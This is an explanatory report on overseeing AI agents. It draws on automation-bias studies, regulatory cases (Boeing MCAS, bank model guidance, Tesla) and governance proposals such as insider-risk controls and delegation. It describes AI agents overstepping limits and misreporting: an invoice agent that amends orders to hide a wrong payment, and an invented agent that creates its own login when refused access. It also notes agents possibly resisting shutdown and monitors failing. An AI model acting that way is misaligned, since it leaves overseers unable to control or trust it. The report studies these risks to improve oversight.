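
The training had a large benefit at the first missed fault, although the groups were tiny. The percentages correspond to about eight people out of ten against two out of 11. By the second missed fault, the difference had gone. The trained students did just as well as before, but the others had caught up, apparently because they had learned the same lesson from one real failure.

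An accounts clerk might not catch up so easily. In the simulator, an overlooked fault pushed the readings out of range within minutes. But if the invoice agent makes a wrong payment and amends the order to match, the clerk may never find out, and so can't learn from it. Seeing a failure in training would then help more than it did in this experiment, because it might be the only one the clerk ever sees. The training also prevents the first mistake, which may matter most when the payment is large.

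But exposure to missed alarms did not reduce errors of commission. Both groups checked about 60% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis, and 74% of all students ordered the wrong repair when the aid's diagnosis was false. Students who caught the false diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings on the earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who did not. Still, a fifth of the students who followed the wrong advice had called up every reading they needed to disprove it.

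An earlier experiment with the same simulation, by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, found the reverse pattern. As Bahner and colleagues summarize it, students who met false diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard a warning, but they did not monitor the system more closely while the aid reported no problems. In both experiments, people came to distrust the function that had failed but kept trusting the other one.

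Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every main function, which was practical for their aid because it had two. An agent that chooses its own steps can fail in more ways than a trainer can rehearse. A clerk who has practiced on duplicate invoices may get good at catching duplicates and still accept an amended order. The trainer would have to choose failures by how much damage they could do and how hard they are to see, and accept that the training would leave some out.

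*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey) compared people whose automated aid failed after different lengths of use, and people experiencing a first or second failure. Failures affected later behavior more strongly than correct operation did. This supports rehearsing failures in training, since a few may affect users' behavior more than a long period of correct operation.

Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants which silent defects they had missed, and the participants then improved. This is the closest comparable evidence on agents, although practice could also explain the improvement.

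### Making people answerable

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether airline pilots check their decisions more when they expect to justify them. The pilots flew simulated flights with opportunities for errors of omission and commission. Holding some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked more and made fewer errors, whichever group they were in.

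This second finding came from an after-the-fact analysis, so it can't show that feeling accountable caused the checking. Careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. The imposed version may have failed because professional pilots already answer for their passengers' lives and a researcher's extra demand added little to that.

Students in a laboratory start with much less at stake. In a 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held students accountable for different aspects of their work with an automated aid. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Holding students accountable for how fast they responded or how well they followed a moving target did not reduce these errors.

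What a company holds people accountable for may therefore matter more than how strictly it does so. Accounts departments often judge clerks by how many invoices they clear, which gives clerks a reason to accept the agent's results quickly. Telling them to "take responsibility" for the agent would not remove that reason. Judging them by the errors found in a random sample of approved payments would be closer to the kind of accountability that worked.

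The results from pilots and students make it plausible that some managers in the "AI employee" experiment checked less well under the employee label partly because they felt less responsible. These results don't show that an instruction from superiors can restore that sense of responsibility.

Accountability affects a person's motivation but not their understanding of the machine. It can also go wrong if the person can't check the machine's work. A clerk who answers for payments but can't see which records the agent changed is more likely to be blamed for an error than to catch it.

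### Changing the task

Two other remedies change what people do, regardless of what they believe. One is to occasionally return the automated task to them. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), participants tracked a target and managed fuel over three 30-minute sessions while an automated routine monitored the engines. For the first 40 minutes, all groups were poor at noticing when the routine failed.

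At that point, everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In a second group, only people whose monitoring had fallen short of a set standard did so. A control group left the task automated throughout. After the automated routine resumed, the first two groups both noticed significantly more of its failures than the control group did.

The experiment followed people for only 40 minutes after the manual period, so it provides little evidence of how often a company would need to repeat that period. The manual period took 10 of the 90 minutes, or 11% of the working time. An accounts department that copied this proportion would have clerks match about 11 of every 100 invoices by hand, which would reduce the saving that justified the agent.

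The department would also get other benefits for its money. Clerks would stay in practice, which addresses one of Bainbridge's concerns about automation. If they matched the invoices before seeing the agent's result, their answers would also serve as a random check on its actual error rate. The version for weaker monitors is cheaper because good monitors don't spend time on it, but a manager can only identify the weaker ones by planting known errors or checking the same payments independently.

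This could work without teaching people anything new about the machine. Ten minutes of manual work may simply get them to look at the engine display again.

The other remedy is to make people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) builds on the finding that people often accept an AI's suggestion even when it is wrong, and that adding an explanation does not appear to help. Some studies suggest that explanations make the problem worse. People may take an explanation as a sign of quality without reading it.

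Researchers tested designs called cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick judgments. One made people decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, one made them wait for it, and one showed it only if they asked. About 200 people took part through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks, according to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*. The designs reduced overreliance on the AI compared with ordinary explanations.

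Deciding first should help because people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Mitchell and colleagues mention this effect, called anchoring, in their paper on agents. A clerk who starts by seeing "95 chairs, pay $9,950" may only ask whether that looks reasonable, while one who has already written down how many chairs arrived can compare that number with the agent's.

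Users disliked these designs, and gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced overreliance most. The same article in Communications of the ACM describes an analysis, led by Louise David of Radboud University, of more than 100 studies. It found that people prefer to avoid mental effort in many kinds of tasks. A company that lets its staff choose how to review an agent's work should expect them to turn these designs off.

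Buçinca and colleagues also found that, on average, the forcing designs helped people more if they scored high on need for cognition, a measure of how motivated someone is to think hard. The designs may therefore help least the people who most need a push to think.

Deciding first also takes time. If it added a minute per invoice, a clerk reviewing 100 invoices a day would spend an extra hour and forty minutes on them. For the large payments in the earlier example, where a five-minute check costs $5, the extra minute would add about $1. That is worth paying for a large payment if it even slightly raises the share of errors a clerk catches, but it is hard to justify for a $40 order of printer paper. A company could use the design only for payments above a threshold.

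A milder version may be enough for some tasks. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested partial explanations, which give only some of the reasoning behind an AI's suggestion. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Each saw a suggested answer with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions.

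A person can work out the answers to both tasks from what is on the screen, but this is often not true of agents' work. To decide independently whether an invoice is payable, a clerk needs the order, the receipt and the contract as they were before the agent touched them. The trial of approval prompts by Hossain and colleagues suggests that forcing someone to think is of limited use if the evidence is missing.

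### Changed beliefs and changed behavior

If wrong mental models cause weak oversight, correcting them should improve what people do. Few of these experiments measured both.

| Intervention | Mental model of the machine | Behavior | Followed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate description of cruise control | Changed, but limits that drivers never met faded | Drivers were more alert before known problems | Six weeks |
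| Briefing on errors people make | Not shown | Fewer wrong instructions followed, no fewer events missed | One session |
| Missed alarms in training | Not shown directly | More checking for faults, no less following of wrong advice | 100 minutes |
| Accountability for accuracy or overall performance | Not shown | Fewer errors among students | One experiment |
| Ten minutes of manual control | Not shown | More failures noticed | 40 minutes |
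| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Not shown | Less overreliance | One experiment |

The cruise control research is the only entry that clearly shows both what users knew and how they behaved, and the two changed together. Drivers who knew about a limit prepared for it, and drivers whose knowledge had faded stopped preparing. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) studied 26 drivers, some of whom already used the system. When it failed, drivers' mental models influenced how they reacted, but their level of trust did not. Teaching people what a machine does may therefore help more than telling them to trust it less. However, mental models were not assigned at random, so drivers with better ones may have differed in other ways.

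Seeing the aid fail probably changed what Bahner's trainees believed about its alarms, since all of them had heard the same warning but only those who had seen a failure acted on it. The log of their mouse clicks can't confirm this. The other remedies could have worked without changing anyone's beliefs. An organization can somewhat improve checking through clearer accountability, manual practice and better-designed approvals, even if its staff still call the agent "automation".

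Nearly everyone in these experiments was an operator, who saw what the machine did and could respond. Managers decide what access an agent gets, how long its login lasts and how many hours clerks have to review its work. A manager may make those decisions once, from a vendor's description, and afterward see only monthly totals. Like someone who reads an idealized account of cruise control but never drives the car, the manager is not the one who encounters the failures that would correct the description.

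Training clerks can't make up for this. A clerk who has learned to distrust a clean exceptions list still can't check 100 invoices a day with time for 20, or revoke the agent's permission to amend orders. A company could instead adapt the method that worked on Bahner's trainees and use it on managers. Before signing the approval form, they would examine a few of the agent's own failed runs, including one it reported as a success. The training would have worked if the managers then granted narrower access or more hours for review.

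## Rules that changed how a technology was classified

Training corrects misunderstandings of a machine a few people at a time, while a regulator can reclassify a technology so that new duties apply to everyone who builds or uses it. According to a common argument, reclassification works because of these duties, without anyone having to change their mind. If so, behavior should improve once the duties take effect, even among people who still misunderstand the technology. Aviation, banking and driving each offer a test of this prediction.

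### A new function described as an addition

Boeing's 737 MAX entered airline service in 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved part of the tail to push the nose down. On one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, and the crew could not recover. The two crashes killed 346 people.

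Boeing employees described MCAS to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, as an addition to Speed Trim, a system already on earlier 737s that adjusts the tail automatically. Congressional investigators found a warning, in an email about a 2013 Boeing meeting, that emphasizing MCAS as "a new function" could mean "greater certification and training impact", according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*. Any resulting simulator training for pilots could have raised Boeing's costs by up to $400 million on its contract with Southwest Airlines alone, CBS News reported.

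The people at that meeting apparently knew that MCAS was new. They kept it in the old category to avoid the duties that came with a new category, and left the FAA and the pilots misunderstanding the system.

A category of another kind then shaped the safety assessment. Engineers rate how bad the failure of a function would be, and the rating determines how rare the failure must be:

| Rating | Highest acceptable rate of failure |
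|---|---|
| Major | About 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | About 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | About 1 in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it |

In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognize the problem and counter it quickly. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the tail, but did not simulate the sensor failure that would make it move. The test pilots therefore never faced the many warnings that the accident crews had to interpret.

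Because MCAS was rated "major", it could rely on one sensor, although the plane carried two. A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled that out. In 2015, a Boeing employee acting as an FAA representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure, but Boeing did not change the design.

Boeing also had evidence that pilots might respond too slowly to MCAS. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic. The standard assumption was that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Boeing changed neither the design nor the training, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*.

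In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. AirInsight, an aviation news site, writes that Boeing hid this redesign and expected pilots to handle a malfunction in a system most of them did not know existed. The safety assessment relied on pilots to deal with an MCAS failure, even though the training plan treated MCAS as too minor for them to learn about.

### Compliance on paper

The FAA might have caught the error, but it had let Boeing do much of the checking. The FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX (32%) to Boeing in 2013, and by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91 (87%), according to the *Final Committee Report* by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

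Government auditors had already found that the FAA's oversight of such arrangements often focused on minor matters such as paperwork errors. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the plane, unions representing the agency's engineers and inspectors warned that audits after certification would probably miss unsafe features. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that a long run of safe flying had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent and encouraged a culture that "equated compliance to safety". Even after the crashes, both organizations maintained that the certification had complied with the rules, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

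The repair to MCAS took effect sooner than the legal reform. *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (Claims Journal, 2020) reports that the FAA required MCAS to use data from two sensors before the MAX could fly again. The plane returned to service after November 2020 with simulator training for pilots and limits on what MCAS could do.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Airliner manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. Except for routine tasks, the FAA may not delegate safety findings until its own staff have checked the assumptions about how people will respond.

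The disclosure rule depends on what a system does, so a manufacturer can no longer avoid reporting a system by calling it an addition to something older. The repair clearly worked in one respect, since a single faulty sensor can no longer set off MCAS. The effect of the law is harder to isolate, because the FAA was also under intense public pressure after two crashes. The law still relies on manufacturers to disclose honestly and on the FAA to have enough engineers to check what it receives.

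### When a spreadsheet counts as a model

Banks use many calculations that can lose them money if wrong, such as formulas that score loan applicants. Staff may think of such a formula as just arithmetic in a spreadsheet and overlook its assumptions. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance, known as SR 11-7, that classified many such tools as "models".

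The Federal Reserve defined a model as any method that uses theories or assumptions from statistics, economics, finance or mathematics to turn data into numerical estimates. The definition does not depend on the software a tool runs on, so a spreadsheet that estimates how many borrowers will default is a model, while one that adds up last month's branch expenses is not.

Once a bank classified a tool as a model, the guidance expected the bank to:

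- list it in an inventory, along with its purpose and limits
- validate it by examining its design, monitoring it in use and comparing its estimates with what happened
- subject it to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of its developers and have enough authority to get it changed

Earlier guidance focused on validation. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank supervisor, adopted the 2011 text in 2017. The FDIC (2024) text explains that banks could match their effort to their use of models, so a bank with a few moderately complex models could do much less.

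Outsiders cannot easily tell how well banks complied, because examiners' reports on individual banks are confidential, but one large failure became public. In January 2012, reviewers at JPMorgan Chase approved a new model for measuring the risk of a portfolio of credit derivatives. The bank's investigation later found that the model ran on a series of spreadsheets and that an employee copied data between them by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which probably halved a measure of volatility and made the portfolio look safer. The portfolio lost about $6 billion in 2012, though its traders' decisions contributed much more to the loss than the formula did.

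JPMorgan had classified these spreadsheets correctly and reviewed them, but the error remained. The bank had met the duty only formally, much as Boeing and the FAA had.

Some small banks may also have done more than the guidance called for. In 2025, the OCC clarified that community banks did not have to validate their models every year. It would have had little reason to do so unless some banks or examiners were treating annual validation as mandatory.

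### How the category shrank in 2026

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the ideas of validation and effective challenge but applies them to fewer tools:

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Which quantitative methods count as models | Those that use statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to produce estimates | Only complex ones that use statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates |
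| Spreadsheets and rule-based software | Included if they met the definition | Simple arithmetic excluded, along with rule-based software that has no such theory behind it |
| Size of bank | Effort in proportion to a bank's use of models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| AI agents | Not mentioned | Excluded, along with generative AI |

The agencies wrote that they will not criticize a bank just for failing to follow the new guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

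The guidance now excludes both a bank's invoice script, because it follows fixed rules, and its invoice agent, because the agencies consider such systems "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies tell banks to use their existing risk management to decide what controls such tools need. A bank that classifies its agent as "automation" may therefore find nothing in the guidance that rules this out.

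Two American Banker articles interpret the exclusion differently. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must sort out agents for themselves. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework and that banks' other legal duties still apply. It also says that the old guidance addressed the risk of using bad models, while the new guidance also recognizes the risk of not using models at all. When a category is broad, reviewing the harmless spreadsheets in it leaves less time for dangerous ones.

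In *OCC's Model Risk Management (2026)*, the bulletin that accompanied the change, the OCC promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. The request would only gather views, not impose rules, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general urged Congress in September to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

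Examiners have more to work with than the April guidance. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI. In November, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its own examiners that does cover agents.

The OCC suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, how much decision-making the bank has handed over to it, and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how sophisticated it is. A simple rule-based program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. This approach partly avoids the question of whether something is a script or an agent, because an examiner would worry about an invoice system that can pay suppliers and amend orders,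 whatever the bank called it. But someone still has to judge how much decision-making the bank has handed over, and a manager who thinks the system follows fixed steps will underestimate it.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists what a bank might record about each system, including the data it can reach, the actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. Monitoring may cover rare events that could do serious harm as well as average performance. The law firm stresses that the framework creates no enforceable standards, so any effect will depend on how examiners use it.

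The framework also calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order from the fall of 2026. The new name covers the same technologies as the old one, plus their "promise" and "potential". The OCC tells examiners not to treat these technologies as a separate category of risk, so the change of name has brought banks no new duties.

### Who has to watch the road

The engineering body SAE International first published its levels of driving automation in 2014. The scale replaced vague terms such as "self-driving" by specifying what the car does and what the person must do at each level.

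| Level | What the car does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road constantly |
| 3 | Drives itself in limited conditions | Take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in limited conditions | Nothing while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Drives itself anywhere | Nothing |

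The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3, because at Level 2 the person is still responsible for noticing hazards. A Level 2 car can appear to drive itself for an hour, which hides this duty. In California, the boundary also affects companies, which need a special permit to test cars on public roads at Level 3 or above, but not at Level 2.

Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving are Level 2 systems, as heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* notes. But from May 2021, Tesla's website described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". So Tesla had the lighter duties of Level 2 while its advertising suggested a higher level of automation.

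California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) filed accusations against Tesla in November 2023. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced the outcome on December 16, 2025. The department adopted an administrative law judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars for 30 days. The department instead put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect.

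Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept both licenses, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already renamed its other driver-assistance system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

The department's announcements report changes in advertising but give no figures on what drivers believe or do. In Teoh's 2018 survey, about half of drivers thought it would be safe to let go of the wheel with Autopilot. The survey could be repeated for comparison, but the results would be hard to interpret because Tesla also changed what it sells, and now offers Full Self-Driving (Supervised) only by monthly subscription in the United States. In addition, people who already own a Tesla may still call its system Autopilot, and the remaining name still contains the words "full self-driving".

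Tesla denies that the old names misled anyone. In a February 2026 court filing, it argued that nobody could buy or use either system without seeing clear statements that it did not make the car autonomous. It added that the department had called no consumers as witnesses and had relied almost entirely on one law professor, according to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026). The objection has some force, because a misleading name can have little effect on people who have read the warnings. But seeing a warning doesn't mean a driver will remember it, and in Beggiato's road study drivers tended to forget limits they had read about but never encountered.

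Private lawsuits have run into a similar problem of proof. In October 2026, a federal appeals court ended the class actions over Tesla's self-driving claims because nothing showed that every member had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The court ruled on whether customers could sue as a group, not on whether the claims were false.

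### Do duties work without changing minds?

Tesla's behavior fits the argument about duties well. It filed its lawsuit on February 13, 2026, and four days later the department confirmed that Tesla had dropped the name. Tesla's view of the name had not changed, but it faced a one-month suspension of its license to sell cars in California.

Boeing worried about whether MCAS counted as new because that classification might have brought more scrutiny and expensive training. Its concern supports the argument that a category matters for reasons beyond what people believe about it.

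But the MCAS case also shows a weakness in the argument, because engineers under a duty to assess a risk can follow the procedure correctly and still reach the wrong answer if their assumptions are wrong. A rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure already existed and could have prevented the crashes. It did not apply because Boeing had rated the failure as less serious, on the false assumption that pilots would respond in time.

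Duties that change the machine don't have this weakness once they are in place. A second sensor protects passengers even if every engineer at Boeing still thinks of MCAS as a small addition. California's action against Tesla, by contrast, changed only Tesla's wording, so it can make driving safer only if the new wording changes what drivers think.

A company could see the same difference with its invoice agent. If every program that pays suppliers has a limit of $5,000 per payment, the limit applies whatever the manager thinks the program is. If the manager must instead fill in a risk assessment, they might have to say whether the program could alter a purchase order. A manager who thinks the agent is a script will answer "no" in good faith, the agent will get a low rating, and the file will look complete. Oversight would then depend on the manager's belief as much as it did before the company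 introduced the form.

Independent challenge is supposed to catch such answers, and it can if the reviewer tests the assumption, for example by giving the agent an invoice that matches only if someone amends the order. The reviewers at JPMorgan and the FAA's auditors show how easy it is to check the documents instead. The 2020 aviation law comes closest to dealing with this because it requires FAA staff to examine the assumptions about how people will respond before the manufacturer can take over the rest.

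The 2026 bank guidance may provide a cleaner test of the whole argument, because some tools that banks had to inventory and validate for 15 years no longer count as models. If banks stop checking these tools, the old requirement was the reason they checked them. If they continue, the old guidance probably changed how staff think about a spreadsheet, or at least gave them a habit that outlasted the rule. Eight months is too short to tell, and researchers would need banks to share inventories that they normally keep private.

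Any rule that attaches duties to a category gives people a reason to stay out of that category. If a company required extra reviews only for "AI agents", a department in a hurry could register its agent as "workflow automation", much as Boeing presented MCAS as part of Speed Trim. Defining the category by what a system can do makes such relabeling harder, but it also covers many ordinary scripts that can post payments. Their owners will complain about reviews they don't need, and a company that gives in to every complaint will end up with a narrower category, as the bank supervisors did.

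## What organizations could treat agents as instead

A company that stops treating its invoice agent as a script still has to decide what the agent's login allows, how clerks check its work and who answers for its mistakes. It could call the agent an employee, but in the firms where that label affected managers, those managers caught fewer errors. Other writers propose treating an agent as a risky insider, a hired delegate or ordinary software. Another proposal is to rate each agent on several properties instead of putting it in a single category.

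### An insider who may err or be compromised

To security staff, an insider is anyone with legitimate access who could harm the company, whether by mistake, out of malice or because an outsider has taken over their account. On October 10, 2026, in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive proposed treating AI models as insiders (Nadella, 2026). Nadella argues that engineers could trace what traditional software did to a specific path through its code, but nobody can trace a model's output to particular training data or settings. He concludes that companies should assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start.

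Organizations could place controls outside the model, where it can't bypass them. An instruction never to amend orders is a control inside the model, and an invoice agent may misread or ignore it. A login without permission to amend orders prevents the change even if the agent attempts it.

Nadella also wants every meaningful action to leave a tamper-proof record that people can read. The company should be able to reconstruct how a result was reached without relying on the model's description of what it did, and no model should be the only check on its own work. In the accounts department, the ledger system would write the log, and a clerk or another system would compare each payment with the warehouse's original receipt.

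An authorized person must always be able to stop the model mid-task, which Nadella compares to an emergency brake. This helps only if somebody sees a reason to stop it, and OpenAI's on-call staff saw none in June. The invoice agent could also amend an order and post the payment within seconds, before anyone reacted, so the company would need a delay before money leaves its account. It would also need a way to find and reverse half-finished changes after a stop.

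Nadella believes that a model provider's assurances do not relieve a company of responsibility. His proposal also calls for companies to tell the people affected when a system fails (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). But the word "insider" could blur responsibility, because a company could present itself as the victim of a treacherous agent. Nguyen and colleagues object to the word "rogue" for a similar reason.

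Nadella repeated the proposal in Sydney in November, arguing that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, as an employee does. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, adds that a brilliant analyst does not automatically get signing rights on the treasury account. Companies record who may approve what, and Neely would include agents in that record. Both compare agents to staff to explain why agents need limits, whereas the "AI employee" label in the Wiles experiment presented the agent as a colleague with six months on the team. Nobody seems to have tested whether managers distinguish between the two comparisons.

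The comparison also leaves gaps. In *AI Agents*, written for the security company Oasis, Dern (2025) points out that agents, unlike employees, often have no designated owner. In Dern's invented example, an agent that cuts cloud computing costs has accidentally received permission to change access settings. When it is refused access to some machines, it creates a new login for itself and never deletes it. Few human insiders can give themselves a second login, so a company that applies its insider procedures to agents would have to add a rule against agents creating identities.

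Both proposals come from companies with a commercial interest. Microsoft, for example, markets Agent 365 as a "unified control plane" for governing agents. That interest is no reason to reject the advice, most of which restates established security practice. But neither Nadella nor Dern offers evidence that people oversee agents better when they think of them this way.

### A delegate with nothing to lose

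Principal–agent theory, a branch of economics, studies what happens when one party hires another who knows more about the work. A company may hire an outside engineer, for example, because it lacks the expertise to tell whether a design meets safety standards. The company can pay for good results, monitor the work and punish failure. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) argues that the theory describes many problems with AI agents well, but that its usual remedies may not work on them.

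Pay works by appealing to self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. Developers might build it in, but an agent that cared about its own money would have a reason to put that money ahead of the company's interests. Pay also addresses motivation, whereas an AI agent often fails because it can't do an unfamiliar task, so a bonus would not help the invoice agent notice that five chairs are missing.

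The threat of dismissal or a damaged reputation has a similar weakness, because it does not make an agent careful in the way it might make a clerk careful. A company can still switch an agent off, though this may be expensive if the business depends on it, and Kolt warns that some agents may be able to resist.

Monitoring carries over better because developers can make an agent record its actions automatically, though people can't read everything it records. Kolt discusses using other AI agents as monitors, but the monitors can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch, and a failure could do more damage if people have come to rely on the monitors.

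Another difference, according to Baum and colleagues, is that managers delegate to people partly through professional training and conversation, so much of what they expect never has to be written down. A trained clerk knows not to change a purchase order to match an invoice, and a manager can ask whether the clerk understands why. Neither training nor conversation works reliably with an AI agent. Baum and colleagues therefore want the person who delegates to set out rules, values and conditions for stopping before the agent starts, then inspect the results and revise the rules. They also hold that this person must answer for what the agent does, even when not at fault, because the person had the chance to take precautions. This is a claim about moral responsibility, and the law may differ.

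Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, turn delegation into rules about access. An agent could hold standing permissions for routine work that is easy to reverse. For high-stakes work, it would get permission only for the duration of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate. If it passed part of the work to another agent, it could pass on only the access that part required.

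They would also divide a task into pieces until somebody can verify the result of each one. With the chair invoice, the agent could have lasting permission to read orders and receipts. In a separate step, it would count the delivered chairs, and a clerk or a simple program could check its count against the warehouse's record. Once somebody had also confirmed the freight charge, the agent would receive permission to pay up to $9,950 on this invoice, the price of 95 chairs plus freight. It would have to ask before amending the order. Each step adds cost, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that close monitoring can make a human worker the cheaper choice for some high-stakes tasks.

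### Ordinary software that the company answers for

Some scholars think the mistake is to compare agents with people. In "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which, in Prospect's summary, transformed the world without requiring a complete overhaul of its laws and politics. On this view, an agent is a product that a company chose, set up and runs.

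Other works apply the same thinking to responsibility. Brookings points out that responsibility looks less clear when people say a system "decided" something than when they say a company configured, tested and deployed a model with known limitations. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that making an agent accountable eliminates accountability instead of sharing it, because the agent can't understand how its actions affect others. *Mind The Gap* (2026) objects to official definitions that describe agents as reasoning and deciding. It argues that regulators who use these definitions end up governing a fiction instead of engineering decisions they could audit.

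This view leads managers to expect different behavior from an agent than they would if they treated it as a script. A manager who treats an agent as a script assumes that it will behave the same way every time and will signal when it fails. Plenty of ordinary software does neither. A bank's fraud filter, for instance, blocks some honest payments and misses some fraudulent ones. The bank is responsible for the filter, and a careful bank measures how often it makes each error instead of assuming that it is right.

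Kapoor and Narayanan don't assume that agents are predictable. They helped write the Rabanser study of agents' consistency, and the Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports their suggestion that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy. For example, suppose an agent gets 95 of 100 invoices right on every run. If it always fails on the same five, the company can send invoices of that kind to a clerk. If it fails on a different five each time, the company can't know in advance which ones to check.

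Organizations can treat agents as software and still use ideas from delegation. Desai and Riedl (2026) use the law on human agents to identify what could go wrong, then ask how computer science can prevent it. An earlier version of their article, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), treats that law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. For example, under that law, human agents are expected to stay within the authority they were given. An engineer could meet the same goal by making the ledger reject any payment above the value of the goods received plus an approved freight charge.

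Objections to humanlike language can go too far. *Mind The Gap* points out that a language model does not deliberate and only predicts probable text. Knowing this doesn't help a clerk decide what to check, but being told "it may change the order to make the totals agree" does. The paper also criticizes the EU's data protection supervisor for warning that agents might "autonomously determine new uses for personal data", on the grounds that this treats AI as an employee who can rethink the job. But an agent could use data in a way nobody planned without resembling a person, so the warning is still useful.

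Many companies manage ordinary software with procedures they wrote for scripts. Treating agents as ordinary software therefore works only where the company also has procedures for software that makes unpredictable mistakes.

Courts may reach a similar view of responsibility through different reasoning. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which covers Indian law, predicts that courts will treat an agent as the instrument of whoever deployed it. It adds that an organization able to configure, constrain and shut down its agent probably also has the kind of control that makes an employer liable for an employee's actions. Installing Nadella's emergency brake would therefore strengthen the evidence that a company controlled its agent.

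### A profile in place of a category

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate each agent from 0 to 5 on four properties:

- Autonomy is how much the agent does without direction or oversight.
- Efficacy, or reach, combines how much the agent can change with how consequential its surroundings are.
- Goal complexity rises as the agent has to break its goal into more parts and balance them.
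- Generality is the range of tasks the agent can perform.

Systems with the same autonomy can differ greatly in how much they can affect. The paper gives an autonomy score of 3 to both AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, and the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to tools. But AlphaGo scores only 1 for efficacy, because it can't affect anything outside the game, while Claude scores 3. A Waymo self-driving car scores 4 for both autonomy and efficacy but only 2 for generality.

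Each property then suggests a type of control. Periodic review may be enough for an agent with little autonomy, while a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. Agents with greater reach need stronger safety measures. If an agent's goal is simple, people can test it by comparing its output with its instructions, but complex goals require more advanced methods. An agent's generality helps determine whether rules for one field are enough.

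Applied to the invoice example, the scale might give these ratings:

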